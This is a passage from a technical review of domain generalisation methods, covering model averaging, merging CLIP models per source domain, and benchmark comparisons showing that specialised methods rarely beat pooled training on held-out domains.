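
bias² + variance/M + (M − 1)/M × covariance

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs, variance measures how much predictions differ from run to run, and covariance measures how much two runs deviate in the same way. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.10, one model has an expected error of 0.14. Averaging 20 models with a covariance of 0.02 reduces this to 0.04 + 0.005 + 0.019 = 0.064. If the models are more alike, with a covariance of 0.08, the error falls only to 0.121. Averaging models from separate runs should therefore reduce error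 more than averaging models from one run, as long as their parameters stay close enough for the approximation to hold.

Under simplifying assumptions about very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues show that the variance grows as the target's inputs move away from the source's, because the training data constrain the predictions less there. This suggests averaging helps most under covariate shift. Under concept drift, all the models learn the old relation and make the same mistake, which is bias. If the squared bias in the example were 0.30, averaging 20 models would lower the error only from 0.40 to 0.324. Ramé and colleagues report that averaging fails on Colored MNIST, as expected from this account.

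In their analysis, part of the error on inputs that never occur in the source domain is also bias, which averaging cannot reduce. The explanation therefore works for PACS only if pretraining has given the network features in which photographs and sketches overlap.

### Fine-tuning without losing what pretraining taught

When developers fine-tune a pretrained network for a new task, they usually replace its last layer with a random one. At first, the random layer makes many errors, and reducing them can distort the useful features in the earlier layers. Developers can avoid this by training only the last layer first, then the whole network. In the experiments by Ramé and colleagues, this raised the average accuracy of pooled training from 64.6% to 65.6%, and of DiWA with 60 runs from 67.1% to 68.0%. The method keeps the features closer to their starting point, so it helps little if those features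 are unsuitable for the target.

Interpolation limits the change after fine-tuning instead. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and co-workers introduced for models such as CLIP, uses the parameters

(1 − α) × pretrained + α × fine-tuned

where α is between 0 and 1. The pretrained model works on a wide range of images, while the fine-tuned one is better at the particular task. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, list results for each domain of DomainNet when it was the target:

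| Target | CLIP without fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| Infographics | 46.4% | 49.5% |
| Paintings | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Quick drawings | 13.7% | 20.1% |
| Photographs | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Sketches | 62.6% | 67.2% |

Interpolation improved accuracy on every kind of drawing or graphic but slightly reduced it on photographs. MIRO, which penalises features that move away from the pretrained ones during training, scored 3.7 points lower than CLIP on photographs and 2.9 points lower on infographics. The advantage of staying close to CLIP depends on what it learned from its pretraining data, which probably included all of these styles.

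### Merging one model per source

Researchers working on vision-language models have recently trained a separate model on each source domain and then combined the models. Ding, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* that sources can conflict during pooled training. On the Terra Incognita dataset, they observed that the loss on one source often rose as the loss on another fell.

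A method called HAM trains one copy of CLIP's image encoder for each source and merges the copies into a single model. One source alone could provide too little data, so each copy also learns from examples from other sources when its confidence in them exceeds its average confidence in its own examples. A penalty discourages updates that point in the opposite direction from the average update, since changes of +0.4 and −0.4 to the same parameter would cancel out in the merged model.

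HAM averages each copy's parameters over its training run, then discards that copy's smallest changes before merging the copies. If three copies change a parameter by 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01, a plain average changes it by 0.21. If HAM discards the two small changes, the merged model keeps the full 0.6. HAM weights all sources equally in the merge because developers do not know which one the target will resemble.

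| Target dataset | CLIP without fine-tuning | Pooled training | HAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.2% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| VLCS | 81.8% | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 82.0% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 33.8% | 59.7% | 61.4% |
| DomainNet | 57.5% | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| Average | 70.3% | 75.6% | 79.0% |

Almost all of the average gain from pooled training comes from Terra Incognita, on which CLIP performs poorly. HAM improves on pooled training on all five datasets. It beats CLIPood, which fine-tunes a single model and averages its weights during training, by a much smaller margin of 0.4 points.

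HAM's success depends more on sharing examples across sources than on merging separate specialists. Without examples from other sources, HAM reached only 54.8% on Terra Incognita, about five points less than pooled training. Sharing examples raised this to 61.4%. Replacing a plain average with HAM's merging rule and adding the penalty made a smaller difference, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 61.4%. On OfficeHome, sharing examples added 1.4 points, and the merging rule and penalty together added 0.8. The copies therefore seem to benefit from much of the same mixing of sources that pooled training provides.

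### Guiding CLIP with a prompt for each source

GuiDG, the method of Li and colleagues, trains specialists much smaller than HAM's. In the first stage, it leaves CLIP unchanged and learns a prompt for each source. Each prompt consists of a few adjustable vectors placed before the class name, where a phrase such as "an art photo of a" would otherwise go. Such prompts have less than 1% as many parameters as CLIP.

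In the second stage, GuiDG keeps the prompts fixed and trains the image encoder together with a small module that weights the prompts for each image. For an unfamiliar drawing, the module might give the cartoon prompt a weight of 0.7, the painting prompt 0.2 and the photograph prompt 0.1. The model then averages the prompts' class scores using these weights. Li and colleagues report improvements over existing fine-tuning methods on standard benchmarks and on ImageNet-DG, a test with few labelled examples that they built from ImageNet and its variants.

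They also argue theoretically for using specialists. A small model needs fewer examples than a large one to perform about as well on new data as in training, so the upper bound on target risk can be smaller for several small specialists than for one large model, even though each specialist learns from only part of the data. One term in this bound is proportional to Σ π′_i/√π_i, where π_i is source i's share of the training data and π′_i its share of the target, so the term grows when a source that is rare in training becomes common in the target. For two hospitals with 90% and 10% of the training data, the sum is about 1.3 if the target has the same proportions and about 3.2 if it resembles only the second hospital.

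The bound assumes that the target's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs and that P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. These assumptions allow a narrower set of targets than group DRO, where P(Y|X) can differ between groups. They do not cover the usual benchmarks, where the target is a new style, such as sketches when the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons. Even for a true mixture, a smaller bound on the specialists' risk does not prove that their actual risk is lower than a single model's.

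## How the methods perform on held-out domains

Researchers usually report the accuracy of their own new methods, and networks, data preparation and tuning differ between papers. Shared benchmarks make the figures easier to compare because every method runs under the same conditions.

### DomainBed in 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight other methods on the seven image datasets of DomainBed. They held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Many earlier papers had varied only the starting weights, so a method could come first because its developers happened to find good settings.

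The table gives accuracy on the held-out domains, in per cent, when source validation chooses the settings.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| Inter-domain Mixup | 84.3 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| Pooled training | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| MLDG | 84.8 | 68.2 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
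| MMD | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

Across the three selection rules, the largest gain in average accuracy over pooled training was 0.9 points, by MMD with leave-one-domain-out selection. Even developers who knew the best method for each dataset in advance would have gained only 0.8 points on average with source validation. The wrong method could lower accuracy by much more, as on DomainNet, where group DRO was 7.5 points less accurate than pooled training.

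The largest lead on a single dataset was MMD's 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, but its standard error is about 1.5 points, so chance could explain it. Choosing better settings had a larger effect there than changing the method. Pooled training reached 52.7% instead of 47.2% when developers used target labels to choose settings (the oracle rule). On OfficeHome, the oracle rule slightly lowered the accuracy of pooled training, from 67.5% to 67.1%. This can happen because the rule did not let developers choose when to stop training.

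On four datasets, pooled training also beat the best averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers. For example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. They suspect this is because they used a larger network (ResNet-50, where most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. Rival methods might improve with the same changes, so the earlier results could still be correct. But some of the progress that earlier papers reported probably came from comparing new methods with a weak version of pooled training.

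An average over target domains can hide large differences between them. Rotated MNIST has six domains, with digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. Pooled training had an error of about 1% on each of the four middle angles, but 4.4% at 0° and 3.3% at 75°. For a middle angle, the training data include digits rotated both less and more, whereas at 0° and 75° the model has to extrapolate.

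### Later claims on the same datasets

Some newer methods beat pooled training by more than one point on these datasets. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters during training, beat it by an average of 2.7 points across five datasets when both were trained for equally long. However, SWAD does not use the differences between domains, so its success does not show that using them helps.

Yeom and colleagues report that RC-ALIGN averages 73.0% accuracy across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, compared with 72.0% for SWAD and 68.9% for pooled training. They ran it in DomainBed's software and chose its settings using validation data from the source domains. Training RC-ALIGN took 1.45 times as long as pooled training.

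On VLCS they also tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training | Average accuracy on VLCS | Accuracy on the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| MLDG (meta-learning alone) | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| Pooled training with class-by-class alignment | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Alignment and meta-learning | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| Alignment, meta-learning and Mixup of features | 81.0% | 68.5% |

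Alignment alone provides 2.1 points of RC-ALIGN's 3.5-point gain. In DomainBed, the largest gain by any alignment method on VLCS with source validation was DANN's 1.3 points. But RC-ALIGN's ablation results include no measure of spread, and its developers produced the figures themselves, on datasets that researchers had been studying for years. An independent test on new domains would be more convincing.

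### Video, sound and machine sensors

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, carried out a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of signal. They tested pooled training and eight specialised methods on six datasets:

- EPIC-Kitchens has films of eight actions, recorded by people wearing a camera in three kitchens.
- HAC shows seven actions, such as running and eating, performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters.
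- HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of motors under four operating conditions, for diagnosing faults.
- MOSI, MOSEI and CH-SIMS are three collections of video clips in which speakers express positive or negative feelings. The clips in CH-SIMS are in Chinese.

For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random ones, and chose among them by source validation. They then trained the chosen version with two more random seeds and averaged the three results. In total they trained 7,402 networks.

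| Dataset and signals | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| HAC, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| HUST Motor, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Speakers' feelings, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over pooled training as marginal. This fits the one or two points gained on HAC and the clips of speakers, but hardly the five points on EPIC-Kitchens or the eight on HUST Motor. Counting every combination of signals, they report ten average accuracies for training on several sources, and three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat pooled training in all ten. MOOSA adds tasks that need no labels, such as predicting one signal from another. CMRF searches for flat minima that suit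 all signals, and JAT trains the network to confuse a domain classifier, as DANN does.

The gain depends on the network, though, so a five-point lead with one type of network is poor evidence of a lead with another. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound networks with transformers, the best of four specialised methods led pooled training by only 0.7 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1.5 on HAC, and MOOSA's accuracy fell below that of pooled training on both datasets.

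The results are also quite uncertain because each method was trained only three times. On HAC with video and sound, the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points for MOOSA and 1.6 for pooled training, so the 2.0-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.2 points. MOOSA ranked higher than pooled training with each of the three seeds, so its lead may be real, but three runs are too few to tell how large it is.

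The ranking of methods also changes from task to task, so a method that does best on one may do poorly on another. MBCD was the most accurate method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound and the least accurate on HUST Motor, where even pooled training beat it.

Adding source domains helped more than any change of method. With pooled training, going from one source domain to several raised accuracy by 8.5 points on EPIC-Kitchens, 7.4 on HAC and 27.3 on HUST Motor. Dong and colleagues conclude that one additional source domain helps more than any method they tested, but on HUST Motor they went from one source domain to three. Adding domains also adds examples, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

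### What the averages leave out

The gap between these methods and a model trained on the target domain varies greatly between domains. In the first kitchen, using video and sound, MBCD reached 59.4%, compared with 60.2% for a model trained on that kitchen's data. On the hardest operating condition in HUST Motor, the best method reached 51.1%, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on that condition.

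Accuracy also varies between classes. When cartoons were the target domain in HAC, the methods correctly classified 51% to 56% of all clips but only 3% to 25% of clips of drinking. None of the specialised methods reliably fixed this.

An input that helps in the source domain can be useless in the target domain. Dong and colleagues trained models on MOSI, which is in English, and tested them on CH-SIMS, which is in Chinese. For all nine methods, removing the text left accuracy on CH-SIMS unchanged or raised it by up to 3.3 points, while removing the sound lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points.

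Accuracy also fell in tests of equipment failure. On HAC, blurring the video lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points and changed the ranking of the methods, with SimMMDG falling from second on clean recordings to seventh. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 37 to 44 points. Randomly hiding one signal during pooled training recovered about four of these points and barely changed accuracy when both signals were available. This is a useful precaution if developers expect a sensor to fail, although most of the loss remains.

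Finally, Dong and colleagues tested models pretrained on web data, without training them on the source domains. The largest CLIP model classified 91.1% of HAC clips correctly, 20 points more than the best method trained on the source domains. On EPIC-Kitchens, it reached only 33.0% and the better of two Qwen vision-language models reached 39.7%, both far below pooled training. Web data contain plenty of cartoons and animals, so HAC's domains were probably not new to CLIP. First-person videos of kitchen work are rarer in web data, and CLIP cannot use sound or vibration.

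### Records in tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* compares 19 methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks. Methods such as IRM, DANN and group DRO over domains require several source domains, which ten of the tasks have. It tunes each method with 100 trials per task and selects the version with the highest accuracy on source validation data.

They included a task only if a well-tuned standard model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on the target. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often a change of domain does harm, only how large the harm is when it occurs. The losses of the best tree-based model range widely:

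| Prediction | What differs between source and target | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
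| Return to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Income | Region | 1.3 |

The medical tasks involve real patients, but none of their target domains is a new hospital. Patients, equipment and record-keeping may all differ at a new hospital, so a drop of about six points between insurance types or admission sources is a poor guide to the drop to expect there.

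No method consistently beat the tree-based models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Several methods designed for robustness had a smaller gap between source and target accuracy, but mostly because they were less accurate on the source. Suppose one model is 90% accurate on source patients and 80% on target patients, and another is 82% and 79% accurate. The second model's gap is 3 points, compared with 10 for the first, but it is less accurate on both groups. A small gap alone is therefore not evidence of a better model, and developers should compare accuracy on the target.

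The gap was larger on tasks where P(Y) changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, so changes in label frequencies can account for about half of the variation in the gap. The gap had no clear relation to the measures of covariate shift or concept drift. These results don't show that label shift causes most of the gap, because covariate shift and concept drift can also change P(Y). In the invented hospital 20% of patients are ill, and in the geriatric ward 55%, although the only difference is the patients' age. When the vaccine made old patients healthier, concept drift alone reduced the share of ill patients to 14%.

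Methods built for label shift suit cases where P(X|Y) stays the same, which a change in P(Y) does not guarantee. This may be why they did not remove the gaps in TableShift and often lowered accuracy in both source and target domains.

### Accuracy inside and outside the source domains

Across all tasks and methods in TableShift, source and target accuracy had a roughly linear relation, with a correlation of 0.81. Miller and co-workers had earlier found such a relation for question-answering models (2020) and image models (2021). Where it holds, developers can improve a model for an unseen domain by improving it on the domains they have. This would help explain why larger networks, better augmentation and careful tuning improved pooled training so much in DomainBed.

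However, the TableShift correlation mixes two effects, because some tasks are easier than others in every domain and some models are better than others on the same task. Suppose all models score about 90% on the source and 85% to 88% on the target in one task, and about 65% on the source and 58% to 61% on the target in another. Together, the two tasks produce a strong correlation even if the best model on the source is the worst on the target within each task, but only the comparison within a task helps someone choose a model.

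The four tasks furthest from the line, which are predicting students' answers, loan repayment, public health insurance and college completion, also have the largest changes in P(Y). A regression on source accuracy and the change in P(Y) accounts for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Developers cannot use it to forecast performance in a new domain, though, because measuring the change in P(Y) requires labels from that domain. The researchers also calculated the 99% figure on the same tasks they used to fit the regression.

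Higher accuracy in the training domains can even come with lower accuracy in the test domain. On Colored MNIST, the more a model relies on colour, the better it does in the training domains and the worse it does in the test domain. On PACS, ordinary Mixup slightly raised accuracy on the source domains and slightly lowered it on the held-out style.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers can try to estimate a model's accuracy on a target domain once they have unlabelled inputs from it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. Because these methods need target inputs, they cannot help before the target exists, but a hospital could use them to check for low accuracy before acting on a model's predictions.

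One of the ten, Difference of Confidences, compares the model's average confidence on the target with its average confidence on source validation data. Suppose a model in the invented hospital predicts illness from age alone and outputs the correct probabilities. It is 90% confident that a young patient is healthy and 60% confident that an old one is ill. Its average confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, which equals its accuracy. In the geriatric ward, average confidence and accuracy both drop to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, so the method predicts the target accuracy exactly.

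Predicting accuracy from a model's confidence fails when a vaccine reduces illness among old patients. The patients' ages stay the same, so the model's confidence does too, and the method predicts an accuracy of 0.84 when the true figure is 0.78. Confidence can track covariate shift if the model's probabilities are correct, but it cannot detect pure concept drift.

Yu and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the models correctly by target accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The table includes two of the better methods, ATC and Agreement. ATC measures the share of target inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a learned threshold, and Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer.

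| Target dataset | What changes | Effective methods out of ten | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| PACS | Styles | 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 2 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | 1 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
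| Terra Incognita | Camera locations | 0 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Most methods work on artificial corruptions, the main test in earlier papers, but they are much less reliable for new hospitals and new cameras. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, a developer who trusted Agreement would tend to choose the worse models. Results on text are also mixed. ATC and Agreement did well on Amazon reviews by new customers, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.81, and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, with 0.81 and 0.82. But two other methods had correlations of −0.78 and −0.85 on CivilComments.

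NICO++ is an exception among datasets of natural photographs because almost every method works on it. The NICO++ paper introduced numerical measures of covariate shift and concept shift and, according to Dong and colleagues, found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. Yu and colleagues cite the paper's finding that NICO++ has more covariate shift and less concept shift than other domain generalisation datasets, and suggest that this is why the methods work. The hospital example supports that explanation.

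Some of the worst results have a simpler cause, which is that the proportion of each label changes between source and target. The method COT compares the labels a model predicts on the target with the true labels in the source, and rates the model lower the more the two distributions differ. In the CelebA test, the target consists only of blond men. Suppose 20% of the people in the source are blond. COT would then give a low rating to a perfect model, which labels everyone in the target as blond, and a higher one to a model that labels only 20% as blond, even though that model is wrong about 80% of the men. COT's rank correlation on CelebA was −0.92.

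A method's estimates can have a correlation of 1 with the models' true accuracies and still be wrong. If three models have accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70% and a method predicts 80%, 85% and 90%, it ranks them perfectly, but every estimate is 20 points too high. A hospital with a single model needs to know that model's accuracy, and these correlations do not measure how close the estimates are to the true values.

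### Why pooled training is hard to beat

The benchmarks may favour pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for each image. One classifier can then be the best in every domain, and a method designed to detect relations that vary between domains has little to correct. This could explain the methods' similar scores, but not why they all do so much worse than a model trained on the target. On HAC, for example, the best method fell short by 22 points, so the methods may be failing to find a classifier that suits every domain, even if one exists.

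Colored MNIST is a useful check because a model has to ignore the relation between colour and label, which varies across domains. All nine methods in DomainBed scored between 51.5% and 52.0% when their settings were chosen by source validation. With settings chosen using target labels, IRM reached 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%, so source validation had failed to select IRM's better models.

Unequal tuning is another possible explanation. Giving every method 20 trials can disadvantage methods with more settings to tune. If a tenth of the possible settings for pooled training are good, 20 random trials have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. Suppose a rival method has two more settings, and only a third of the range of each works. Then about 1.1% of its combinations are good, and 20 trials have about a 20% chance of finding one.

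MMD's improvement on DomainNet after a change in its range of settings suggests that tuning can greatly affect a single method's results. But limited tuning is unlikely to fully explain why the specialised methods don't consistently do better. TableShift gave every method 100 trials, five times as many as DomainBed, and the specialised methods still had no consistent advantage.

Pretraining could also shrink the differences between methods, because a network that already has suitable features gains little from the training method. The largest gain in the multimodal benchmark is consistent with this. It came on HUST Motor, where the network had only four layers and no pretraining, whereas the video, sound and text networks in the other tasks were mostly pretrained. But DomainBed also used small networks for its two digit datasets, and the methods were practically tied on those. The motor data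 also differ from the other datasets in many other ways, so the lack of pretraining may not explain the gain. Training the same methods on the same data with and without pretraining would be a better test.

The remaining explanation is that the methods' assumptions often fail. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that each method assumes a different kind of invariance and that developers cannot test the assumption in advance. A method should gain on tasks where its assumption holds and lose on tasks where the assumption fails, so its average should be near that of pooled training. MBCD's results on kitchens and motors fit this pattern, as do DANN's results in DomainBed, where it gained 1.3 points on VLCS and lost 2.8 on DomainNet.

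Failed assumptions and undemanding benchmarks seem to explain more of the evidence than tuning or pretraining. If the benchmarks are the problem, specialised methods should show larger gains on tasks where P(Y|X) varies between domains. WhyShift contains such tasks, and robust methods did not consistently improve accuracy there. This suggests that failed assumptions are the better explanation, at least for tabular data. The question is more open for images, because P(Y|X) hardly varies between domains in most of the usual datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that these are the right datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few of them. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more realistic tests.
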